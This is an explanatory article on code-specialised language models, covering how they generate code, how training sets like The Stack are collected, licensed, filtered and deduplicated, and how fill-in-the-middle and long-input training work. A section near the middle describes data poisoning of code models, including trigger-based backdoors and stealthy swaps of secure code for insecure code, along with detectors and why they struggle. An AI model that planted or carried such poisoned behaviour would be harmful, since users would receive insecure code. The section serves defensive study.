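# Code-specialised language models: how they are trained, what they write, and how to check their code

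## What a code-specialised model is

A code-specialised language model is a language model whose developers weighted its training towards source code so that it can write, complete and repair programs. OpenAI's Codex (2021) was an early example, and later ones include StarCoder, Code Llama and the Qwen Coder series. Some developers train such a model on code from the start, while others take a general model and train it further on code. Programmers use these models in an editor to suggest the next few lines, or give them a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug. General models also write code, so the two kinds differ in how much their training emphasises it.

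### How a language model writes a program

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary software then chooses one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so a program of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs. Models write code the same way they write prose, though code benefits from some tokens of its own. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built Codex from OpenAI's general model GPT-3, and they report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that GPT-3's tokens were inefficient for indentation. They added tokens for runs of spaces, which let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

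One of their test problems, slightly reworded here, makes a convenient example. The model receives the name of a Python function and a description of what it should return:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return a new list with 1 added to each element of l."""
```

A correct next line is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, which goes through the list, calls each element `i`, and collects `i + 1`. Suppose the model has got as far as `return [i + 1 for i in`. It might now give the token `l` a probability of 0.85 and the token `range` 0.12, with the remainder spread over thousands of others (the figures are invented for illustration). The software may always take the likeliest token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws, about one run in eight will continue with `range`. From there the likeliest ending is a phrase that Python programmers type constantly,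 and the line becomes:

```python
    return [i + 1 for i in range(len(l))]
```

This Python code runs without an error, but `i` now stands for a position in the list, counted from 0, instead of an element. Given `[1, 2, 3]`, the function returns `[1, 2, 3]` when it should return `[2, 3, 4]`. Given `[0, 1, 2]`, it returns the right answer only because each element equals its position.

Mistakes like this one result from how the model learns its probabilities. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. The model becomes good at estimating what programmers tend to write after a given beginning. This is often correct, but generating it doesn't involve running the program or comparing it with the request. Programmers therefore rely on tests, small programs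 that call the function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. A test that uses `[1, 2, 3]` catches the mistake above, but one that uses `[0, 1, 2]` misses it.

Chen and colleagues measured how well a program's likelihood predicts its correctness. A single attempt by the 12-billion-parameter Codex passed the tests for the list function with a probability of 0.9. The probability was 0.17 for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple scrambling of text. They also gave 164 problems to a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, which wrote 100 programs for each. At least one program passed on 77.5% of the problems. The program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability passed on 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. The model's probabilities are therefore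 some guide to correctness, but on a third of the problems the top-ranked program failed even though another of the hundred passed. Newer models handle far larger tasks, but a program they rate as likely can still be wrong.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and agents

A base model has only learned to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. This is useful in an editor but less useful in a conversation, where the model may follow a question with another question, as a forum page might. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of requests and good responses. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models from Meta that includes both kinds, and a version with extra training on Python. When a user asked the instruction-tuned version how to list the text files changed in the last month,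 it gave a one-line shell command and explained each part.

Code Llama is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own machines and train it further. Users of a closed model such as GPT-4 can only send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. But open-weight models do not always come with open training data. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), Lozhkov, Li and colleagues objected that the developers of Code Llama and several other open-weight models had not disclosed what they trained on. Programmers therefore could not find out whether their own code was in the data, and other researchers could not tell whether a model had already seen the problems in a test. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues published identifiers of the source files used to train StarCoder2. Few other developers have disclosed as much. Mozilla's *The State of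 Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

A coding agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model generates a command, for instance to open a file or run the tests. The software, called a scaffold, executes the command and adds its output to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent that had written `range(len(l))` could run a test, receive the failure message and change the line, which a model generating code in a single pass cannot do. On a shared project, an agent's work often ends in a pull request, a proposed change that other people review, typically over several rounds, before one of them merges it.

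### Three routes to specialisation

BigCode, an open collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, trained its StarCoder models from scratch. The StarCoder2 models have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and were trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens. Such models are often called "code-only", which is slightly inaccurate, since Lozhkov and colleagues also trained StarCoder2 on bug reports, pull requests, documentation and some ordinary prose about mathematics and programming. A team that trains from scratch can know all the data its model was trained on, whereas a team that starts with someone else's parameters also inherits the effects of data it may never have seen.

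Most early code models were trained on code from the start, according to Rozière and colleagues, but Codex and Code Llama each began with a general model. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on 159 gigabytes of Python. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens (a trillion for the largest version), 85% of them code. Chen and colleagues expected GPT-3's grasp of English to make Codex better, but starting from GPT-3 only made training faster and did not improve the end result. Rozière and colleagues found that, for a given training budget, a model that started from Llama 2 outperformed the same architecture trained on code alone. The two results are compatible if starting from a general model mainly reduces the training needed, which matters when the budget is fixed and matters less when there is enough code to learn from. Chen and colleagues suspected that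 the size of their code dataset explained the lack of improvement.

The third route also starts from a general model but aims at agents, and its training material includes tasks as well as text. To make Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba gave a general base model further training on trillions of tokens, a stage known as mid-training, and then trained it to follow requests and complete tasks. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team took pull requests from GitHub, the largest host of shared code, and separated each into the faulty program, the repair and the tests that distinguish the two. It also created about 800,000 further tasks by planting bugs in working projects. Each task came with an environment in which an agent could run the code, so the test results could serve as a training signal.

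Companies now combine these routes. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, released Composer 2. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had built it by further training Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did something similar with the later Kimi K3. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Kimi K3 had already had extensive training in agentic coding before Cognition began. Moonshot nevertheless presents it as a general model, and it is hard to say at what point a general model with that history would count as specialised.

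The starting model's earlier training also affects how much specialisation can add. On one version of FrontierCode, a coding test that Cognition runs, the company's training raised Kimi K3's score from 44.2% to 50.0%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports a much larger gain on the same version, from 21.5% to 45.5%, for Inkling-Small, a general model from the American company Thinking Machines. The models differ in size, and Cognition used mid-training only for Inkling-Small, but the results are what one would expect if specialisation mostly supplies practice that the starting model lacked.

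### From Codex to the agent models

Chen and colleagues described Codex in July 2021, and a separate production version powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code in the editor. Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers by January 2024. The best-known open-weight models came about two years after Codex. BigCode released StarCoder on 4 May 2023, and Meta released Code Llama later that year, adding a 70-billion-parameter version some months after the smaller ones. StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder were released in 2024.

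By then developers were starting to build models that could complete whole tasks, not just write single functions. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model designed with agents in mind, and later used it to generate sample solutions for training the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-Next. More agent models followed in 2026: Composer 2 in March, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code in June, and Cognition's SWE-1.7 in July and SWE-2 in September.

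Code Llama and StarCoder2 no longer compete with newer coding models. Neither appears in the comparisons that Moonshot, JetBrains and Cognition published with their coding models between June and November 2026. StarCoder2's training data has remained useful for longer than the model, and the Qwen Team drew on The Stack v2, the collection that BigCode assembled for StarCoder2, to teach Qwen3-Coder-Next to fill gaps in existing code. Code Llama's lasting contribution is mainly its approach of starting with a general model, as Qwen3-Coder-Next and Cognition's SWE-2 also did.

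### Specialised models in late 2026

The strongest coding models are now general ones. The clearest evidence comes from Cognition, which had a reason to prefer the opposite result. When it released SWE-2.1 on 24 November 2026, the company reported a score of 41.3% on its own test, FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 43.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 46.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 47.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The same three models led SWE-2.1 by more than ten points on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work at the command line. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) also attributes much of the model's improvement in coding to less specialised training, which aimed at general intelligence and long tasks and included material from science and cybersecurity.

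Moonshot's releases follow the same pattern. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) presents a model built for programming and recommends the older K2.6 for writing and conversation. The company's next flagship, released a month later, was a general model again, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* advertises it for coding, knowledge work and reasoning. K3 scored 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1, compared with the 30.1% that Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) recorded for K2.7 Code in *SWE-1.7*. K3 is nearly three times the size of K2.7 Code, so the comparison doesn't show whether its breadth or its size explains the higher score. In the Qwen family, CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) named the general Qwen 3.6 as the practical choice for running at home, even though the family had a dedicated coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next.

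New specialised models still appear, largely because they are cheap or fast, or because a company can run them itself. Kimi K2.7 Code scored below GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on all three coding tests that Moonshot listed. Yet on 1 July 2026 it became the first open-weight model that Copilot users could select, and GitHub (2026) described it as a lower-cost option. In October the toolmaker JetBrains released Mellum2.1, which uses only 2.5 billion of its 12 billion parameters for each token. JetBrains' *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026) recommends it as a fast worker inside a larger system of agents, running on the customer's own hardware. AlternativeTo's *JetBrains releases Mellum2.1 Instruct* (2026) reports that Mellum2.1 Instruct, a version for simpler tasks, followed in November.

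"Specialised" and "open-weight" are separate properties. Kimi K3 is a general model with open weights. SWE-2 Flash, which Cognition released on 4 November, is specialised, but the company plans to share its weights only with industry partners and researchers, citing the risk of misuse in cyberattacks.

Code from either kind of model can work and still leave open whether it is secure, whether someone can review it, and where it came from. Suppose an agent opens a pull request and every test passes. The tests check that the program does what its users want, but they seldom check whether an attacker could make it do something else. The change still needs a decision from someone on whether to merge it, and that person may face several thousand lines that no colleague wrote or can explain. Some of those lines may be close copies of a file in the training data, under a licence whose conditions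 nobody on the project has read. The project's history may not show that a model wrote the code unless someone records it at the time.

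## Collecting and cleaning source code for training

Developers of code models take most of their training data from public repositories, which store a project's files and the history of changes to them. Many of these files are duplicates, some hold machine-generated data, and a few contain passwords or malicious programs. Developers therefore discard much of what they collect, and their choices determine which code the model learns from and who wrote it.

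The best-documented collection is The Stack, which BigCode built in two versions. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories for the first version (*The Stack*, 2022). The repositories contained 51.8 billion files, of which only about a tenth were distinct. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes The Stack v2 (2024) as the current industry standard.

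### Choosing repositories and reading their licences

For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues started with the September 2023 version of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. They took only the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch, the line of development that a project treats as current. This left out old versions and unfinished experiments.

Lozhkov and colleagues then had to find out which licence covered each file. Permissive licences, such as MIT, allow reuse with light conditions such as attribution, while copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also require derived works to carry the same licence. GHArchive, a public log of activity on GitHub, records a licence for some repositories, but it had none for 96.93% of those in the collection. Many of these still stated a licence in a file, so the team searched them for files with names like LICENSE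 or README and ran ScanCode, a licence-detection program, on those files. If ScanCode found an MIT licence in a project's top folder, for instance, they applied it to the files in that folder and its subfolders.

This procedure sorted the files into permissively licensed, non-permissively licensed and, where the search found no licence, unlicensed. The Stack v1 included only permissively licensed files, but The Stack v2 also includes unlicensed ones. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded code under commercial licences because its creators did not intend others to use it commercially. They excluded copyleft code because they were unsure how its community felt about training on it, and because there was relatively little of it. They gave no such reason for including the unlicensed files.

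The most likely reason is volume. Kocetkov and colleagues had found no licence in more than 80% of their repositories, and keeping only permissively licensed files cut their data in 30 popular languages from 29.6 terabytes to 3.1. They also tested how this restriction affected performance by training 350-million-parameter models on different selections of Python code. The models were evaluated on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that OpenAI wrote for Codex. With near-duplicates removed from the training data and 100 attempts allowed per problem, the model trained on permissively licensed code solved 37.0% of the problems, while the one trained on code under all licences solved 44.0%.

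The rule is hard to defend as a way of respecting programmers' wishes. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) point out in *Cracks in The Stack* that code without a licence is "all rights reserved" by default. A programmer who publishes a file without a licence has therefore granted fewer rights than one who publishes under a copyleft licence. Whether training requires permission at all is a separate legal question.

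Copying between projects also causes errors in the licence check. If someone pastes a GPL file into a project with an MIT licence, the procedure labels the file as MIT. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for such cases with World of Code, a research archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects. About 15% of the 583 million file versions in The Stack v2 appeared in more than one project, and for two-thirds of these the dataset named a different project from the one where the file first appeared. About 2.9 million file versions, or 0.5% of the collection, originated in projects with restrictive licences. This estimate assumes that a project's licence covers all its files, which is not always true. Even so, a developer who trains on The Stack v2 cannot promise that the model was trained on no copyleft code.

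### Languages and quality filters

The Stack v1 identified programming languages by file extension, which is unreliable because some languages share one, as MATLAB and Objective-C share `.m`. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues used a classifier based on GitHub's language-detection software, and it recognised 658 languages. Fifteen volunteers then looked through files with about 1,000 extensions and rejected 130 of the extensions, which removed 39 languages and left 619. Many of the 39 were data formats, such as those for spreadsheet tables, film subtitles and three-dimensional models.

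The quality filters are simple rules that a computer can apply to hundreds of millions of files:

- Lozhkov and colleagues removed files with more than 100,000 lines. For most languages they also removed files whose lines averaged over 100 characters or included one of over 1,000.
- They removed files in which letters made up less than a quarter of the characters, and files with long stretches of encoded data.
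- They removed files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines.
- They kept a web page only if its visible text came to at least 100 characters and a fifth of the file.

Rules like these are good at finding data and machine output, but they don't check whether a program is correct. The list function from the previous section that returned positions instead of elements would pass all of them.

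Lozhkov and colleagues also limited the amount of data in some languages so that they would not dominate, for instance by cutting Java and JavaScript to 200 gigabytes each. In 32 popular languages, the filters and limits reduced the data from 6,457 gigabytes to 1,923, but the number of files fell by only a third. The discarded files were therefore about five times as large, on average, as those kept.

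### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find by reducing each file to a short fingerprint and comparing the fingerprints. But programmers often change copied files slightly, and altering one character changes the fingerprint. Lozhkov and colleagues therefore also removed near-duplicates. They split each file into tokens (here, roughly words) and listed every sequence of five consecutive tokens. The overlap between two files is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. They treated files with an overlap of 0.7 or more as duplicates.

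A file of 100 tokens contains 96 five-token sequences, assumed here to be all distinct. Changing one token in the middle alters the five sequences that contain it and leaves the other 91 unchanged. The two versions share those 91 sequences and each has five of its own, which makes 101 in total. The overlap is 91/101, or 0.90, so the files count as duplicates. A file of 12 tokens has only eight sequences, and the same change alters five of them. The overlap falls to 3/13, or 0.23, so both files stay in the collection.

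| Difference between the two files | Sequences in each | Shared | Distinct in total | Overlap | Duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 100 | 96 | 91 | 101 | 0.90 | Yes |
| One token in 12 | 8 | 3 | 13 | 0.23 | No |
| Ten well-spaced tokens in 100 | 96 | 46 | 146 | 0.32 | No |

The last row shows the result when a programmer copies a file and renames a variable that occurs ten times. The program behaves exactly as before, but the test classifies it as new. Changing a single token in the middle is enough to keep the test from detecting any copy shorter than 33 tokens.

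Comparing every pair of files would take far too long, since 700 million files form more than 200 quadrillion pairs. A technique called MinHash avoids this by assigning a random-looking number to every sequence and keeping only the smallest number from each file. For the two 100-token files, any of the 101 distinct sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The files have the same minimum if that sequence is one of the 91 they share, and different minimums otherwise. The chance that the minimums agree is therefore 91/101, which is the overlap. Repeating this with many different numberings gives a good estimate of the overlap from a short list of minimums. Software then groups files that have matching parts of their lists, so it never has to compare most pairs. Because the overlap is only estimated, some pairs close to the 0.7 threshold will fall on the wrong side of it.

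Removing near-duplicates greatly improved the small models that Kocetkov and colleagues trained. They used a stricter definition of a duplicate, with a threshold of 0.85, and still removed 38.6% of their permissive files and more than half of the volume. The share of HumanEval problems that the model solved within 100 attempts rose from 27.2% to 37.0%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it rose from 45.0% to 54.7%. Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that this may be because a model uses up part of its capacity memorising text that it sees repeatedly.

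Removing duplicates also requires a rule for which copy to keep. Lozhkov and colleagues preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, GitHub's counts of how many people have bookmarked a project or copied it to work on, and broke ties by the date of the latest change. This rule does not always select the best version, because a popular project can contain an old copy of a file.

### Personal data, test problems, malware and opt-outs

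Public code contains personal details and secrets that people never meant to publish. Lozhkov and colleagues used StarPII, a model that recognises names, email addresses, passwords, access keys, IP addresses and usernames, to redact this information from the code. They replaced each author's username in discussions with a number, so that a reader could still follow who was replying to whom. They removed only email addresses from scientific papers and did not redact Wikipedia.

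They also removed files that contained problems or answers from HumanEval and several other tests, since a model that has seen the answers can score misleadingly high. The search ignored differences in spacing but matched exact wording, so it could miss paraphrased problems.

They scanned for malware with ClamAV, an antivirus program, using an additional set of signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. They removed 59,442 of 654 million files (0.009%) as a result. Kocetkov and colleagues had not fully scanned The Stack v1 and warned its users that it might contain malicious code.

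The last step let programmers withdraw their work. BigCode runs a website called "Am I in The Stack", where anyone can enter a GitHub username and see which of that user's repositories are in the collection. Before training StarCoder2, the project announced its plans on X and accepted removal requests until 20 November 2023. It then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, which took 22,066 files out of the source code.

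The small number of requests could mean that few programmers objected, or that few had heard of the collection. When Kocetkov and colleagues set up the opt-out procedure, it covered only repositories under the programmer's own username, so copies of a file in other people's projects would remain. BigCode asks people who download the data to switch to the newest version, which leaves out withdrawn code, but this has no effect on models already trained.

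### What outsiders can check

BigCode published identifiers for StarCoder2's source files. Each identifier depends only on the file's contents, so anyone who has a file can compute its identifier and look for it in the list. Lozhkov and colleagues also released a full-text search of the code and a smaller tool that checks whether a long passage appears word for word anywhere in the training data, including the documentation and textbooks.

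Meta disclosed much less about Code Llama. Rozière and colleagues report that 85% of the training text was code, 8% was about code and 7% was general. The code dataset was 859 gigabytes, and the model went through it about twice. They say only that the dataset was "publicly available code" from which they had removed near-duplicates.

Jahanshahi and Mockus could trace the files in The Stack v2, and so criticise it, only because BigCode had published the list. Nobody outside Meta can repeat their audit on Code Llama's training data, and there is no reason to assume that this data would do better.

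### What developers had added by 2026

Newer training sets include more information about how a project's files fit together. BigCode trained the original StarCoder on files joined at random, so a file that called a function was rarely next to the file that defined it. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues kept each repository's files together, in random order. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on about 600 billion tokens of data arranged by repository. By comparison, the largest StarCoder2 model's entire training set contained 913 billion distinct tokens. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the repository data helped more than single files alone. The team also increased the number of programming languages from 92 in Qwen2.5-Coder to 370.

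Pull requests have become more important too, because they record how programmers change existing code. Lozhkov and colleagues began with about 300 million. They discarded those that bots had opened, those that nobody had approved or merged, and those under non-permissive licences, among others, and then sampled the rest. The remaining 3.3 million or so supplied only 2% of the tokens for the largest model. The Qwen Team used substantially more pull requests than it had for Qwen2.5-Coder. It built runnable tasks from them and also turned them into training texts, each giving a description of the problem, then the code before the change, and then the edit that solved the problem. The team added other files from the same repository, some of them unhelpful, so that the model would have to learn to find the fault.

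A more unusual addition is text that another model has rewritten. Web pages about programming contain useful explanations, but these are often mixed with advertisements, menus and broken formatting. The Qwen Team had its larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, turn such pages into clean, structured documents. It then compared models trained on the original and the rewritten pages:

| Test | What the model has to do | Original pages | Rewritten pages |
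|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | Write short Python functions | 54.38 | 63.09 |
| MultiPL-E | Write similar functions in other languages | 36.02 | 48.35 |
| CRUXEval | Work out the input or output of a short program | 57.13 | 58.94 |

The gains are large for writing code and small for working out what a program does. Cleaner formatting may not account for all of them, because the rewriting model was good at writing code and could have corrected mistakes or improved examples. In that case, the new model was partly learning from the older one. The comparison doesn't separate these effects.

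Rewriting can also introduce errors. When the Qwen Team asked a model to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia, it sometimes invented references and web addresses, so the team allowed only changes that preserved the original content. Rewriting also makes training data harder to trace, because a tool that searches for exact passages, like the one BigCode released, would not find a page that a model had reworded.

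### What the cleaning steps miss

A malware scan finds files that resemble known malicious programs, but it isn't designed to find security flaws that honest programmers introduce by mistake. For example, a file might build a database query by pasting in whatever a website's visitor has typed, which lets an attacker enter their own commands. Such a file passes the malware scan because it isn't malware, and it passes the quality filters too.

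Jahanshahi and Mockus found many files with known security faults in The Stack v2. They searched the smallest and most heavily filtered version of the collection for files that a programmer had later repaired. In 19,944 cases, the description of the repair mentioned an entry in CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. These cases covered 6,947 different entries. The faulty versions remained even though Lozhkov and colleagues took the latest state of every repository, probably partly because programmers who copy a file into another project often don't copy later repairs to it. Half of all the updates that Jahanshahi and Mockus found dated from before about June 2020, so model developers could have replaced many old files with better ones before training.

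The true number of vulnerable files is probably higher, since a programmer may fix a fault without mentioning its CVE number. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that faulty training files make a model's output less secure, although it is reasonable to expect some effect.

Other harmful material looks ordinary because the danger lies outside the code. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested commercial models with requests a developer might make, and some of the resulting programs contained the addresses of scam websites. The paper attributes this to malicious pages in the training data and notes that taking down such a page does not remove it from datasets that already include it.

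An attacker can also plant bad examples, which is known as data poisoning. The attacker publishes code where developers are likely to collect it and hopes that a model will learn to reproduce its flaws. In many versions of the attack, the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. Defenders can look for these triggers. The detector in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) identified examples from four poisoning techniques with accuracies between 90.3% and 95.5%. Such a detector would still be difficult to use on a large collection. If it wrongly flagged 5% of clean files, it would raise about 33 million false alarms among the 654 million files that Lozhkov and colleagues scanned.

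Poisoned examples without a trigger are harder to find. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied an attack that replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job, leaving the task description unchanged. She assembled 1,610 pairs of descriptions and Python programs, with both a secure and an insecure program for 375 of the descriptions. After training three small models on poisoned data, she tried to find the bad examples in three ways. Two methods look for examples that produce unusual activity inside the trained model, and neither could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The third, a static analyser, looks for defects by reading code without running it. It missed some insecure programs and flagged some safe ones.

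It makes sense that the first two methods failed, because a poisoned example of this kind is much like any other insecure code. The model learns the same thing from it whether or not its author meant harm. But the experiment is a limited guide to current practice, because the two models whose sizes Improta gives have only about 220 million parameters, and she poisoned a small dataset for further training. The results don't show how many files an attacker would need to plant in a collection the size of The Stack v2.

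Some researchers check the finished model instead. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a scanner that looks for signs of poisoning in the code a model generates. Such a scanner needs no access to the training data, so in principle people could use it even when a model's developers have not disclosed that data.

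## Pretraining on code

After cleaning their data, developers use it to set the model's parameters in a stage called pretraining. This stage takes most of the computation and gives the model most of what it learns about code. The basic method is the same for code as for prose, but developers of code models rearrange some of the files and train on unusually long inputs.

### The training objective

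During pretraining the model receives text from the dataset and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes the average negative log-probability, or loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less likely tokens add more.

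Suppose a training file contains the line `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, and the model has reached `return [i + 1 for i`. Three tokens remain (the probabilities are invented):

| Next token in the file | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| `in` | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| `l` | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| `]` | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The loss is the average of the last column, about 0.10. If the file had continued with `range`, which had a probability of 0.12, instead of `l`, that token would have contributed 2.12, about 13 times as much as `l`. An algorithm then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the second case, this would make `range` more likely after similar beginnings, whether or not it was correct there.

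Researchers often report perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The model can predict the token at every position in a sequence in a single pass because the whole text already exists during training. Rozière and colleagues trained Code Llama on about four million tokens per step, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, so 500 billion tokens take about 125,000 steps.

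Some developers now leave certain tokens out of the average, so the model still reads them but does not learn to produce them. The Qwen Team did this with highly repetitive passages, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) excluded material that a model should not imitate, such as timestamps and the long, random-looking identifiers of code changes.

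### Fill-in-the-middle

Programmers often add code in the middle of a file, where the lines below the cursor matter as much as those above it. Suppose that someone wants a model to supply the second line of this function:

```python
def average(l: list):
    total = sum(l)
    return total / len(l)
```

A model that receives only the first line might well generate `return sum(l) / len(l)`. This is correct on its own, but the function would then return before reaching the existing last line. To write a line that fits, the model also needs the code that follows.

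Fill-in-the-middle training provides this by changing the data and leaving the model's design alone. In the version that Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) of OpenAI set out in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, software splits a file at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix. It then moves the middle to the end and puts a marker token before each part. In the rearranged function below, the words in parentheses stand for marker tokens:

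```text
(prefix starts)
def average(l: list):
(suffix starts)
    return total / len(l)
(middle starts)
    total = sum(l)
(end)
```

The model then trains on this text as usual, predicting one token after another. By the time it reaches the middle, it has already processed the code on both sides. In an editor, the software arranges the code around the cursor in the same format, and the model generates code until it produces the end marker. Bavarian and colleagues included all three parts in the loss, so the model kept learning ordinary prediction from the same files. Their preliminary experiments suggested that including all three was crucial.

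The software can also put the suffix first, followed by the prefix and the middle. This order saves computation in an editor because the software can reuse its calculations for the suffix as the programmer types and the prefix grows.

Rozière and colleagues applied the transformation to Code Llama's training documents with a probability of 0.9, leaving out documents too long for a single input, and split the transformed documents evenly between the two rearranged orders. They trained the 34-billion-parameter model without the transformation. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues randomly selected half of the repositories and then transformed half of the chunks in each, where a chunk is essentially one file. About a quarter of the files were transformed, a far smaller share than in Code Llama's data.

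The two orders gave Code Llama different strengths. When Rozière and colleagues removed single lines from correct HumanEval solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model filled 83.3% of the gaps correctly with the suffix first and 74.1% with the prefix first. When they removed random stretches of characters, which could begin in the middle of a word, it filled 39.0% correctly with the suffix first and 59.7% with the prefix first. The suffix-first training text never had a token split between the prefix and the middle, so the model was not trained to finish half a word in that format. For example, after `enu` it generated `emrate` instead of the `merate` needed to complete the Python function name `enumerate`.

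### What infilling costs in ordinary generation

Bavarian and colleagues tested whether training on rearranged files makes a model worse at writing code from start to finish. They compared models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, half of them trained with 50% of the data rearranged. They called infilling "free" because the loss on ordinary text was the same with and without the rearrangement.

Infilling training can slightly lower a model's benchmark scores even when it barely changes the loss. Rozière and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama with and without infilling and also found almost identical losses (0.407 with infilling and 0.408 without, for the smaller model). But when they averaged the scores on HumanEval and MBPP for one, ten and a hundred attempts per problem, infilling lowered the average by 0.6 percentage points for the smaller model and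 1.1 for the larger. For comparison, one HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points. With a single attempt, the smaller model did slightly better on HumanEval after infilling training. Meta accepted the lower average because completing code at the cursor is one of the main uses of such a model.

A later experiment found a larger effect in smaller models. Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*, trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same data, two of them with infilling at a rate of 0.7. One of these two had its middles cut at random. For the other, most of the middles were complete units of the program, such as an expression, a statement or a function. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of the familiar tests with many more checks, and SAFIM measures infilling:

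| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | SAFIM (control-flow gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infilling | 15.9% | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| Random middles | 11.6% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
| Mostly complete units | 15.9% | 35.3% | 41.2% |

When trained with complete units, the model learned to fill gaps without getting worse at ordinary generation. Gong and colleagues suggest that random cuts hurt performance because they break up coherent code. Complete units also did better than random cuts in models with eight billion parameters (37.8% against 32.3% on HumanEval+). However, no model of that size was trained on the same amount of data without infilling, so the evidence for a four-point loss comes only from the small models. A tenth of the infilling examples still had random cuts, because a model trained only on complete units fails when a gap starts partway through a unit.

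Bavarian and colleagues found that a model taught infilling after pretraining needs much more computation to reach the same level than one that learns it during pretraining. The Qwen Team therefore included infilling in the mid-training of Qwen3-Coder-Next. Some examples used a new form, in which the model writes an edit made up of a passage to find and the text to replace it with. This worked better than marker tokens for the same amount of data, probably because it resembles the pull requests elsewhere in the training set.

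### Long inputs

To call a function from another file correctly, a model usually needs to have that file in its input. Llama 2 and the first stage of StarCoder2 used inputs of 4,096 tokens, which is too short for most projects. Longer inputs require much more computation because attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones, makes roughly four times as many comparisons when the input doubles in length. Both teams therefore did most of their training on short inputs and then added a briefer stage with 16,384 tokens.

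The model also has to keep track of how far apart two tokens are. Llama 2 makes its comparisons in many parallel units called attention heads, each of which represents a token by 128 numbers. Rotary position encoding treats these as 64 pairs, pictures each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. At position n, pair number i (counting from 0 to 63) turns by

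n × base^(−2i/128) radians

Both tokens in a comparison have turned in this way, so the result depends on the distance between them. The first pair turns quickly and works like the second hand of a clock, while later pairs turn more and more slowly. A pair returns to its starting angle after 2π × base^(2i/128) positions. Llama 2 used a base of 10,000, and Rozière and colleagues raised it to 1,000,000 for Code Llama:

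| Pair | Positions per full turn, base 10,000 | Positions per full turn, base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First (i = 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Middle (i = 32) | 628 | 6,283 |
| Last (i = 63) | about 54,000 | about 5 million |

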